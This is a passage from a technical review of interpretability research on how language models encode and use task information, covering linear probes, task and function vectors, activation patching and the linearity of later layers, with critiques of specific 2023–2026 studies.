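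If the instruction affects the states at the query's tokens, it might also make the query's own properties easier to read from those states. For example, a request to check a comment for toxicity could move the states for toxic and harmless comments further apart. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, older models with at most a few hundred million parameters and no instruction tuning. They wrote five prompt templates for each of four tasks: detecting toxicity, judging sentiment, classifying topics, and deciding whether one statement follows from another. The controls were five templates of random words and the text with no prompt.

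A linear classifier was trained to predict the class of the text, mostly from the average of all the tokens' hidden states in one of the last two layers. Relevant prompts did not consistently help. With BERT's last layer, the F1 score for detecting toxic comments, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 60.65 without a prompt, 61.55 with toxicity prompts, 61.57 with sentiment prompts and 61.11 with random words. With GPT-2, toxicity prompts lowered the score from 60.25 to 59.63.

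A further control explains what kind of change could matter. The researchers encoded the text and the instruction separately and averaged the two vectors, and the differences between prompts almost vanished. This is what the mathematics predicts. Adding a fixed vector c to every state h changes a linear score to

w·(h + c) + b = w·h + (b + w·c),

so a new offset cancels the shift exactly. An instruction can make the classes of a query easier or harder to separate only if it changes different queries' states in different ways. The ordinary prompts did this to a small extent, but so did random words.

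This finding is compatible with the accurate task probe on OLMo 2. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy predicted the class of the text, and every text in a given condition came with the same kind of prompt. A model's states can clearly distinguish instructions without making the answer any easier to read from an average of its final states. The researchers also acknowledge that their models are a poor test of modern instruction following.

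### Whether the model will comply

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to try to predict, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, whether a model would follow an instruction. They combined five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 requests, such as writing a résumé. They call the requests "tasks", although the instruction type is closer to what "task" means for the OLMo 2 probe, and the request is closer to a query. Four chat models (Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini) wrote the answers, and simple programs checked whether the answers followed the instructions.

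The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across the four models on new requests with familiar instruction types, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 on an instruction type missing from training. Probes also transferred poorly to new types with an expanded dataset of 25 instruction types.

The researchers infer that the models have a direction for compliance that works across requests but not across instruction types. A simpler possibility is that the probe detects only the instruction type. Suppose a model follows one type of instruction 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, with equally many cases of each. Three-quarters of the successes then come from the first type, and seven-eighths of the failures come from the second. A probe that detects only the type would rank a success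 above a failure with probability 0.75 × 0.875 ≈ 0.66. Counting ties as half adds another 0.16, so the AUROC is about 0.81. On a single new type, the probe would score 0.5 because all the cases would be tied.

The split by request suggests that one probe covered all five instruction types together. Such a probe could have produced the reported pattern by detecting only the instruction type, because success rates varied between types. For example, Phi-3-mini, which had the highest AUROC, followed the keyword-frequency instruction every time. Measuring AUROC within each type would remove this effect.

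There is some evidence that the direction encodes more than the instruction type. When Heo and colleagues shifted last-layer states along it, success rates rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, to between 59% and 74%. Shifts in random directions lowered success rates by 2 to 8 points.

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that compliance is predictable in advance. Rocchetti and Ferrara studied nine kinds of constraint in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their probes performed at chance on the tokens between the prompt and the response, then rose to 85–95% accuracy during the response. They conclude that models monitor constraints as they write and do not plan ahead.

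The chance result is uninformative because of how the experiment was designed. Rocchetti and Ferrara did not have the model under test write responses during the experiment. They gave it prompts followed by fixed texts from four language models and existing collections. To create a failure, they paired a prompt with a correct response to a different version of it, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words. Before the response begins, the hidden state depends only on the prompt. If each prompt precedes successes and failures equally often, as the balanced design suggests, identical states carry both labels and no probe can beat 50%. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each model wrote its own answer and always chose the highest-scoring token, so the prompt determined the outcome and a signal could exist before the first word.

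The two studies agree more on whether different constraints share a common representation. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained specialist probes for single constraints and a general probe for all nine. The specialists' mean accuracy across layers and positions was 75% for Gemma, 76% for Llama and 71% for Qwen, compared with 68%, 72% and 63% for the general probe. These averages include the positions before the response, which pull them towards 50%. However, the general probe scored higher than the topic specialist in all three models.

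They then took the directions one probe relied on out of the states and measured how much another probe's accuracy fell. Removing the general probe's directions had little effect on most specialist probes. Together with the poor transfer to new instruction types, this is evidence against a single linear signal for "the instruction is being followed". These results don't show whether the models represent each instruction clearly.

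### Surface features first, operations later

Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that constraints became detectable at different depths. Probes for character count, word count, JSON format and the exclusion of a word passed 90% accuracy within the first layers. Probes for topic, sentiment, toxicity, formality and the inclusion of a word peaked later. They interpret this as a progression from structure to meaning. That does not easily explain why including a word and excluding it fall into different groups, since both require the same check with opposite outcomes. The way they built each dataset may explain part of the order. Their layer curves also average linear and nonlinear probes, so the curves do not show exactly at which layer each constraint becomes linearly separable.

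A similar progression appears when a model must infer the task from examples. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which three pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. They generated 1,600 such tasks with programs that combine a layout (which objects appear and where), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (what to do to them). For example, a task might show a hollow rectangle surrounded by markers and require the solver to recolour everything inside the rectangle. Each task also belongs to one of 16 broader concepts, such as "Inside and Outside".

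The researchers took the hidden state at the closing bracket of the third example, before the new grid, and averaged it over eight sets of examples for the same task. They then measured how often a task's averaged state was closer, by angle, to another task's with the same label than to one with a different label (chance is 50%).

In Qwen3.5-27B, layout gave the strongest separation in early layers. Separation by action rose from 61.6% at layer 0 to 73.4% at layer 39, then fell to 70.5% at the last layer. At layer 39, separation was 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector. Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-9B showed similar shifts, with action peaking between 67.9% and 69.7%.

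Tasks with the same action can also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison with tasks matched for layout, grid size, colours and the number of changed cells. Under the strictest matching, separation by action fell sharply in early layers, but its peak fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Visual features alone gave 59.96% on the same comparisons. This matching controls for surface similarity more strongly than any of the studies of worded instructions did, and the results suggest that the middle layers represent something about the operation itself.

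These percentages are not comparable with a probe's accuracy. The angle between two states depends on all their directions, while a probe can give zero weight to directions that don't help separate them. A hyperplane could perfectly separate two actions that score only a little above 50% here. The measure also doesn't show that the model uses the grouping, as Mondorf and colleagues point out. Qwen3.5-27B solved all ten test grids for only 23.17% of the tasks.

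### What counts as an early layer

Five of the six studies allow some comparison by depth. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy looked only at the top of each model.

| Study | Label | Position of the state | Where separation was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saglam and colleagues | Step-by-step sentence present or absent | End of prompt, after the question | Rose with depth to 100% |
| Zhang and Rayz, general model | Harder or easier; higher or lower Bloom level | After the start of the exercise | Layers 29 and 28 of 48 |
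| Zhang and Rayz, coding model | The same | The same | Layers 28 and 36 of 48 |
| Heo and colleagues | Compliance | End of prompt | Layer 14 of 32, or 16 of 40 |
| Rocchetti and Ferrara | Whether a given text satisfies the constraint | Mainly during and after the response | First layers for length and format, later ones for meaning and style |
| Mondorf and colleagues | Action required | After the examples, before the new grid | Layer 39 in Qwen3.5-27B, 34 in Gemma 4 31B, 20 in GPT-OSS-120B, 30 in Qwen3.5-9B |

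Researchers use the same names for different depths, so a statement that instructions separate "early" means little without the layer number and the total number of layers. Heo and colleagues report that early layers predict compliance slightly better than later ones, but their "early" layer is 40–44% of the way up, and they tested nothing below it. Their "middle" layer is about 80% of the way up. Zhang and Rayz describe a peak at layer 36 of 48 as deep, although at 75% of the way up it is lower than Heo and colleagues' "middle" layer.

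A model can identify a task before it reads the query and still represent that task most separably well past its first layers. In the grid puzzles, the state at the end of the third example comes before the new grid, so any information it contains about the required action is present early in the text. That information is weak and largely visual in the first layers of Qwen3.5-27B, and most distinct at layer 39.

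For judging whether later tokens can use the task state, the first layer at which a probe works well on new wordings may be more useful than the layer where its accuracy peaks. Suppose a probe reaches 99% accuracy at layer 10 and peaks at 99.5% at layer 30. Nearly all the information was available to later tokens 20 layers before the peak.

None of the six studies provides this figure for a worded instruction. Saglam and colleagues and Zhang and Rayz used worded instructions but read the states after the query had begun. Mondorf and colleagues read the states before the query but used examples to specify the tasks. The missing experiment would train the OLMo 2 probe on the end-of-instruction token, separately at every layer, and test it on instructions worded without the task's key words.

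## Tokens where a task can be decoded but not transferred

A prompt can show a task through examples instead of stating it in an instruction, as in "hot → cold, narrow → wide, tall →". Researchers have used such prompts to test whether a probe can identify the task from a hidden state (decoding) and whether the model does the task when they copy that state into a prompt with no examples or instruction (transfer). At many tokens, a probe identifies the task almost perfectly but the state does not transfer.

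### The first transfer tests

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt with examples and called it a task vector. The arrow follows the query, so its state could depend on the query. They therefore computed the state with a dummy query, such as "plum", and copied it over the arrow's state in a prompt that contained only the real query and an arrow. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples, compared with 10–20% without the copied state. In a t-SNE plot, task vectors from LLaMA 7B formed a separate cluster for each task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues contrast this plot with their own.

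In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much individual attention heads could raise the probability of the right answer. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output at the last token with its average output on correct examples. They then summed the average outputs of the most effective heads to get a function vector, which they added to a hidden state instead of overwriting it. In prompts with only a query, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

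### One token transfers, the others mostly do not

Both studies took their vectors from the end of the prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined whether earlier tokens also have transferable states. They tested the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 14 short-answer tasks, such as giving an antonym, translating a word into French or picking the last of five words.

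Every example in their prompts has the form "Q: true A: false", with a line break before the "A". All tasks therefore share five format tokens: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A", and the colon before the answer. Any difference between tasks in these tokens' states must come from the words around them.

Li and colleagues tested decodability by training linear classifiers on 100 states per task at each layer and token position, holding out 25% of the states. Chance accuracy was about 7%. They tested transfer by copying the state of each format token into the same token of a prompt that contained only a query. They chose the best layer for each task and token on 50 queries, used that layer for the remaining queries, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

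Once the prompt contained one complete example, the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at all five format tokens. In most tasks, only the colon before the answer had a transferable state, and transferring the states of the other tokens restored almost no accuracy. In a few tasks, such as picking the first of five words, transfers from other tokens had some success. Li and colleagues attribute this to cases where the answer begins with the same token as the query, so the model can succeed by copying.

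Differences in vocabulary could make tasks easy to decode, but accuracy remained high for classifiers trained on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary. However, these tasks differ in the length of their answers. Picking the first word gives one word, while reversing a list of five gives five. A classifier could use the length of the answers in the examples without detecting the operation.

The state at the last colon can combine evidence from many examples. Li and colleagues took vectors from prompts with up to 32 examples and found that those from longer prompts restored more accuracy, roughly in step with the model's own improvement from the extra examples. The exceptions were two tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models became much better at counting with more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples restored less than half of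 that accuracy at all three model sizes.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model must track intermediate results to count, and that it may not store them in one token's state or may be unable to resume counting from a copied state. Their results with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters fit this explanation less well. The counting tasks again transferred poorly, but so did translation into French and picking the first of five words, which need little such tracking.

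Some prompts combined tasks, for example asking for an antonym and then a product's maker, so that "opponent, iDisk" becomes "ally, Apple". Copying the state at the colon restored only the first task. For the later tasks, the researchers copied the state at the comma before each answer. In the 27B Gemma model, this gave 41% accuracy on the next answer, compared with 0.3% when they put the colon's state at the comma. They conclude that models form transferable task states "just in time", shortly before using them, while information that identifies the task persists throughout the context.

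### Why a readable state may fail to transfer

A probe and the later layers of a model apply different weights to the same state. The researcher fits the probe's weights to the states, so the probe can use even a tiny difference between tasks if it is consistent. Suppose one task sets a number in the state to 0.01, another sets it to −0.01, and nothing else affects it. A probe can separate the two tasks perfectly, but a unit in a later layer that responds only when this number exceeds 0.5 will respond to neither.

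The directions that best reveal a task can also differ from those that affect the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares the two in Qwen3-VL-8B, using navigation and Boolean logic problems. At layer 8, a probe using the whole state told the two problem types apart perfectly. The type could be read from the single direction with the strongest causal effect only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. In models that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found some states that affected the count although a probe could barely read it from them, and others that revealed the count but had little effect on it.

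The insertion point also matters. In the main test by Li and colleagues, a state from "Q" goes into a "Q" before the query, so later tokens must retrieve it through attention, whereas a state from the last colon goes directly into the token where the model produces its answer. A failure at "Q" might therefore mean that later tokens do not retrieve the task information from that position, even if it is usable.

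Some tokens that fail the main test can still supply or receive useful task information under other conditions. Copying the state from the colon after "Q" into the colon before the answer partly restored some tasks. In the Qwen3 models, an effective vector from the last colon also worked to some extent at other tokens.

The information that classifiers use to identify the task is fairly consistent across tokens. In the 27B Gemma model, classifiers trained only on the other format tokens identified the task at the last colon with 75–81% accuracy for list operations and 100% accuracy for the other tasks. If the same classifier works at both places, the information it uses cannot explain why the task transfers from the last colon but not from the other format tokens. The transferable states must differ in some other way, such as signal strength or additional information.

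A task representation may also be spread over several tokens. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the final example, but replacing the state there with one from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any layer tested. Replacing the states of all the example answers at once, at layer 8 of 28, made the model switch from repeating a word to capitalising it in 94% of cases. This was one of the best results among 56 task pairs, and the average was 16.7%.

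The prompts in that experiment still contained the other examples, so the model still had evidence for the original task after one state was replaced. Cheng and Zhang did not test the final colon before the answer. Hendel and colleagues had inserted a conflicting task vector at the corresponding position, the last arrow, while leaving the examples in place. For three pairs of tasks, the models then did the inserted task with 77–95% accuracy. The two results are compatible if the model keeps task information in several places and combines it at the last token.

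Whether a task transfers also depends on the prompt that receives the vector. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that a function vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's success on comparison tasks from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the operation open, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation.

Quirke also shows why a transfer test needs controls. Copying one head's output from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying in the head's output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head's output affected the model, but it did not specifically carry the instruction to add.

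### Whether "eager" and "just in time" conflict

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that models process instructions eagerly, because they found a compact task representation at the end of the instruction, before the query. Li and colleagues found that transferable states form mainly at the colon after the query. The experiments differ in several ways, so these conclusions may not conflict.

| | Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
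|---|---|---|
| How the prompt gives the task | A worded instruction | Examples |
| Source of the most effective state | Only the end of the instruction tested | Colon before the answer |
| Where they inserted the state | A filler token before the query | Usually the same format token |
| Layers replaced at once | One or several | One |
| Measure of success | Change in the answer's rank or logit | Exact match with the answer |

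The way transfer is measured could by itself explain much of the disagreement. Copying a state can greatly improve the right answer's rank without making it the top answer, and an exact-match test still counts this as a failure.

Replacing states at only one layer could also miss an early representation, since the states that Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied worked better in combination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss representations spread over several layers or tokens. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that earlier researchers improved task vectors by combining states from several layers and arrows.

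Instructions and examples also differ in when they specify the task. An instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." is complete at the full stop. Examples provide evidence gradually, and the model can gather it again at the last colon by attending to all of them. A model given examples may therefore benefit less from forming a compact state before the query arrives.

In Li and colleagues' prompts, the closest match to the end-of-instruction token is the colon after the final "Q", just before the query. Copying its state into the last colon partly restored some tasks. The causal mask prevents this state from depending on the query, so at least some usable task information is present before the query. The state at the last colon, however, can depend on a query. Li and colleagues used dummy queries, which remove the influence of the real query but not of having received a query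 at all.

A model could therefore form a partial task representation at the end of the instruction, then use it with the query and the original words to build a stronger one just before the answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' result supports the claim that the early representation exists, but it does not show that the model computes the task only once. A direct comparison would require copying states from both positions in the same instructed prompts, using the same layers and measure of success.

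### Function vectors from instructions and examples

Findings about examples might not apply to instructions if models use different components for the two. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this by extracting function vectors from instructed prompts. They replaced each instruction with text that did not describe the task, then measured how much each attention head's average output from the original prompts raised the probability of the right answer. They summed the outputs of the 20 most effective heads to form the function vector.

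In the best models, adding these vectors when the prompt had no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Vectors from instructions and vectors from examples relied on mostly different heads. The top 20 heads for each kind had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Four is well above chance, because two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average.

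Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, as one would expect if they carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit may come from the larger intervention. Combining instruction-selected heads with average outputs from examples generally worked better than combining example-selected heads with average outputs from instructions, so the two mechanisms are related but not interchangeable.

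Post-training may make task information easier to transfer without making it much easier to decode. Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from instructions became more effective in the 7B OLMo 2 model after supervised fine-tuning, and again after preference training. Yet Bigoulaeva and colleagues' probe could already separate the tasks in the base models. The comparison is indirect because Davidson and colleagues took their vectors from the last token of the prompt, after the query, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues probed the end of the instruction.

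### Shared heads that output task words

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap between instructions and examples by looking for a different kind of head. They multiplied each head's output by the matrix that normally converts the final state into token scores. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, the highest-scoring tokens described the task. One such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words such as "cities" when the task was to name a country's capital, and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

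On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and examples. Davidson and colleagues found a small overlap among heads chosen by their effect on the answer, but the two results are compatible because the studies selected heads differently. Yang and colleagues counted a head as lexical if one of its top ten tokens was on a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts, which is a fairly loose criterion.

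The vocabulary criterion also misses other kinds of task representation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that function vectors producing correct answers over 90% of the time still translated into incoherent lists of tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested the effects of the lexical heads by copying the heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only a query. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task did not work. Across 17 tasks, the copied outputs recovered from about 10% to 90% of task performance, so in some tasks most of the mechanism must be outside these heads.

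These heads may partly explain why small changes in wording affect accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonym queries varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads and produced stronger outputs from them. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. A task signal can evidently be present but too weak to determine the answer, as in the example of a state that differs by only 0.01.

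The intended task can also compete with another one. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the maker, "Dodge". The second example fits both "name the maker" and "name the country". Such ambiguous examples weakened the lexical heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one. A probe could detect the intended task in such a prompt even though the model performs the other one.

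### Information readable in early layers but not in later ones

Decoding and patching can also give different depths at a single token. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studied how a model represents a conversation partner's expertise, which is an inferred property rather than a task. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote 28 dialogues about planning research for the study, with characters who ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials.

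The researchers then read the hidden state just before the model's next turn, at every fourth of its 80 layers. A linear probe at layer 8 classified the partner into one of four levels with 79% accuracy. A classifier using five surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, reached 32%. The probe's accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40.

For pairs of dialogues that differed in the partner's expertise, Okamoto and Sarti added the difference between the two states to the state from one dialogue. They measured the effect as

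E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target),

where p is the confidence of a probe at the last layer that the partner has the expertise level from the source dialogue. A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means that the whole difference reaches the last layer. The effect was 0.01 after a patch at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward. They conclude that the model encodes expertise early but begins to use it only around the middle of the network.

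The low value at layer 8 is good evidence that the early state at this token does not by itself determine the later one. The rise with depth is harder to interpret, because it would tend to appear for almost any difference between two dialogues. Adding the full difference turns the target's state into the source's state at that layer. About 70 layers can still bring in information from the unchanged dialogue after an early patch, but few can after a late one. The last-layer probe is also a doubtful measure of expertise, since probes in the second half of the network could barely decode expertise on new dialogues.

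Late patches changed the final hidden state but hardly affected which token the model would produce next. About one in three of the five most likely next tokens changed, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities was only about 10⁻⁸. A divergence that small means that less than 0.01% of the total probability moved, so the tokens that changed must have been extremely unlikely.

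## How linearly later layers act on a task vector

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found that the later layers of a language model acted on a task vector almost as a single matrix would. This is the strongest evidence that models use task information linearly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that the effects of instruction vectors at different layers do not simply add up. Both results can be right, though they seem opposed, because "linear" refers to different things in the two studies.

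### Training a task vector

Earlier researchers took task vectors from the hidden states or attention heads of a model that had read examples. Yang and colleagues trained theirs directly. They gave the model a prompt with only a query, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment:", and added a vector θ to the hidden state of the last token at one layer. They then adjusted θ to minimise

−log p(correct answer | query, θ).

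Gradient descent computes how a small change in each number of θ would affect this quantity, then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model's weights stay fixed, so in Llama 3.1 8B the method trains only 4,096 numbers.

The researchers tested three word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and four text classification tasks. With trained vectors added at layer 16 of 32, Llama 3.1 8B reached an average accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 37.8% for vectors from hidden states and 37.3% for function vectors. The model scored just under 80% when it read eight examples instead. A trained vector added at the fourth token of the prompt gave 78.4% accuracy, while the other two kinds scored below 3% there.

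A vector that works this well is convenient for studying how later layers use it. But it may not resemble any state the model forms when it reads an instruction, because training finds whatever vector those layers convert most effectively into correct answers.

### Replacing the remaining layers with one matrix

Let H be the last token's final hidden state without the vector, and H′ the same state with it. If the layers in between act linearly on θ, then

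H′ − H ≈ Wθ,

where W is the same matrix for every prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, W has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. Yang and colleagues fitted one such matrix for each layer at which they added a vector. They used only SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that the model has to label "positive" or "negative".

A single vector θ cannot determine W, because many matrices map θ to the same output. The researchers therefore added random noise with half the norm of θ to produce a different vector for each prompt.

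To test the fitted matrix, they used it to construct a new task vector. Let u be the sum of the two vectors that the model uses to score "positive" and "negative". According to the matrix, adding a vector v changes the sum of the two scores by

u·(Wv) = (Wᵀu)·v.

Among vectors of a given length, the one in the direction Wᵀu increases this sum the most. The researchers scaled Wᵀu to the length of θ and added it to the model in place of θ. This vector should fail if W describes the later layers badly. At most layers, Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate with this vector as with θ. Results were similar in seven other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, again with exceptions at certain layers.

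The researchers also derived a way to predict where the reconstruction would fail, based on how much the two vectors differ in their fitted effects on the label scores. Across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this difference had a correlation of −0.49 with the reconstructed vector's accuracy (p = 0.004), so it explains only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between layers.

A second matrix predicted the whole final state from the state at an earlier layer, after the addition of θ. On new reviews, its predictions gave more correct labels than scoring the earlier state directly. The test is useful because the matrix has to carry information about each review, but direct scoring is a weak baseline because the model's middle layers were never trained for it.

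### What the fitted matrix leaves open

Sentiment classification is a favourable case for a linear account because the vector only has to make the model answer with a sentiment label. The model's ordinary processing of the review determines which one. Suppose that without the vector, a good review gives "positive" a score of 3, "negative" a score of 1 and an irrelevant word a score of 6. For a bad review, the first two scores are reversed. Adding 5 to both label scores, whatever the review, gives the correct label the highest score in both cases.

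Wθ can do only this because it does not depend on the query. It could not reproduce the earlier example of a network that returns x for task 0 and −x for task 1. Yang and colleagues showed that their trained vectors work on tasks with many possible answers, such as antonyms, but they did not fit the matrix W on those tasks.

The reconstructed vector also overlaps with the original, θ. Before rescaling, their dot product is (Wᵀu)·θ = u·(Wθ), which is the fitted effect of θ on the two label scores. When θ raises those scores under the fitted matrix, the dot product is positive, so the reconstructed vector has a component in the direction of θ. The angle between the two vectors would show how much of the reconstruction's success might come from this overlap.

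Adding noise to θ also doesn't test whether half the vector has half the effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to θ, so noise half as long as θ typically changes the component along θ by less than 1%. The matrix therefore describes the layers' behaviour only near one strength of the vector.

The small amount of data is another limitation. The researchers used at most 1,000 SST-2 prompts, and their notation assigns one noisy vector to each. With fewer samples than dimensions, some matrix can reproduce almost any set of outputs exactly, as with the randomly labelled states in the discussion of probes. Their theoretical guarantee requires the number of samples to grow faster than the dimension, which is unlikely to hold for 1,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions. The success of the reconstructed vectors is therefore more informative than the guarantee.

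### Rotation in early layers and scaling in late ones

Any square matrix W can be written as W = QΣ, where Σ stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions and Q then rotates the result, possibly with a reflection. Yang and colleagues used this decomposition to explain why vectors trained for early and late layers look different.

In Llama 3 8B, the researchers multiplied task vectors by the matrix that produces token scores. The highest-scoring tokens were variants of "positive" and "negative" for the layer 24 vector, but unrelated fragments such as "tring" and "erk" for the layer 8 vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, applying the rotation Q to early vectors made them point towards the label tokens. The angle between a vector θ and its rotated version Qθ shrank with depth in all eight models. The researchers conclude that later layers rotate an early vector towards the answer tokens but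 mostly change the size of a late one.

The switch occurred between layers 18 and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors added before it affected the label scores only several layers later, while vectors added after it affected them immediately. When the model read examples instead, its hidden states also began to align with the label tokens at about this depth.

Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, were exceptions to the pattern in decoded tokens. Even their vectors from three-quarters of the way up the network decoded mostly to irrelevant words. Llama 2 13B was an exception in the opposite direction, with "negative" and "positive" already among the top ten tokens for its early vector.

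The architecture partly explains the decline in rotation. A vector added after the last block reaches the final state unchanged, so W must be the identity matrix there. A vector added slightly earlier has only a few blocks left to turn it, so training has to make it point towards the right tokens from the start. The more informative finding is that a single rotation for all SST-2 prompts can turn an early vector towards the labels.

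The layers could do this through attention. If an attention head gives the last token weight c, adding θ to that token's state adds c·Aθ to the head's output, where A is a fixed matrix (ignoring normalisation). The effect is linear as long as c does not change. The researchers summed Aθ over all later heads, scaled the sum to the length of θ, and used it as a task vector. This vector recovered much of the improvement in five models, but did not work well in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. They attribute the remaining gap to nonlinear effects, such as changes in the attention weights.

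### How examples combine into a function vector

Linearity can also describe how a model forms a task vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked whether the function vector from a prompt with several examples is a sum of contributions from the individual examples. To isolate the contribution of example i, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples and calculated a function vector vᵢ. They then approximated the vector from the complete prompt as

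v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

A sum of this kind is not surprising for a single attention head, because the head's output is already a weighted sum of vectors from different tokens. But softmax calculates the weights from the whole prompt, so they could differ from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, with one weight for each example's position.

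In Gemma 2 2B, the approximation had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true function vector and explained at least 87.5% of the variation on average. Adding the approximated vectors to prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the true vectors gave. The fit was also better than with mismatched example vectors, so the good fit is not only a result of having several vectors to combine.

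The examples' contributions add almost linearly, but they are not independent. In a prompt about the past tense, the example "let: let" also fits the task of copying the word, while "make: made" does not. In the intact model with ten examples, 61% of the attention that the heads gave to examples went to the unambiguous ones. This share fell to 32% when the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another. Other examples can therefore change how much a given example counts, even if the final vector is close to a weighted sum. A single set of weights may still fit such prompts well if the unambiguous examples are always in the same positions, as they were in these attention tests.

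Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to how the function vector forms. They state that it does not rule out nonlinear interaction or competition later in the model, including when the model carries out the task.

### Heads that turn the vector into an answer

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies what happens to a function vector after it is inserted. The task uses patterns of arbitrary tokens in which the third token repeats either the first (rule ABA) or the second (rule ABB). A prompt without examples contains only A and B, so it doesn't indicate which rule applies.

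Earlier work found three groups of attention heads that contribute to this task. Abstraction heads represent the roles of tokens in the examples, induction heads apply the pattern to the query, and retrieval heads recover the output token. Wessel averaged head outputs from Gemma 2 2B over prompts with ten examples, summed them into one function vector per rule, and added each vector at layer 12 of 26. Wessel then set the outputs of selected heads to zero at the last token.

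| Intervention in a prompt without examples | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, seven induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, nine retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The function vector is an average over prompts with many different tokens, so it cannot contain the token that a new prompt requires. If it only added a fixed change to the final state, it would favour the same tokens in every prompt. The results better fit a mechanism in which the vector specifies the rule and the retrieval heads use it to copy the right token from the query. The SST-2 experiment did not require this query-dependent use of the vector.

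The retrieval heads help to copy the answer, so disabling them would probably hurt performance no matter how the model received the rule. The drop in performance therefore does not show that these heads read the function vector directly. Disabling the induction heads has a much smaller effect, so not every group of important heads is equally necessary once the vector is present.

Wessel also varied the strength of the vector, which the noise in the SST-2 experiment hardly changed. On ABA, accuracy was 2% at the original strength, 22% at five times that strength, 55% at ten times, 86% at 25 times and 84.5% at 50 times, but it fell to 21.5% at 100 times. Accuracy can rise and then fall even if every token's score changes linearly with strength, because the right answer's score can pass that of the token that originally ranked first, then be passed by that of a third token whose score rises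 faster. Even so, the fall in accuracy means that success at one strength cannot be extrapolated to another.

### A limit on what one vector can express

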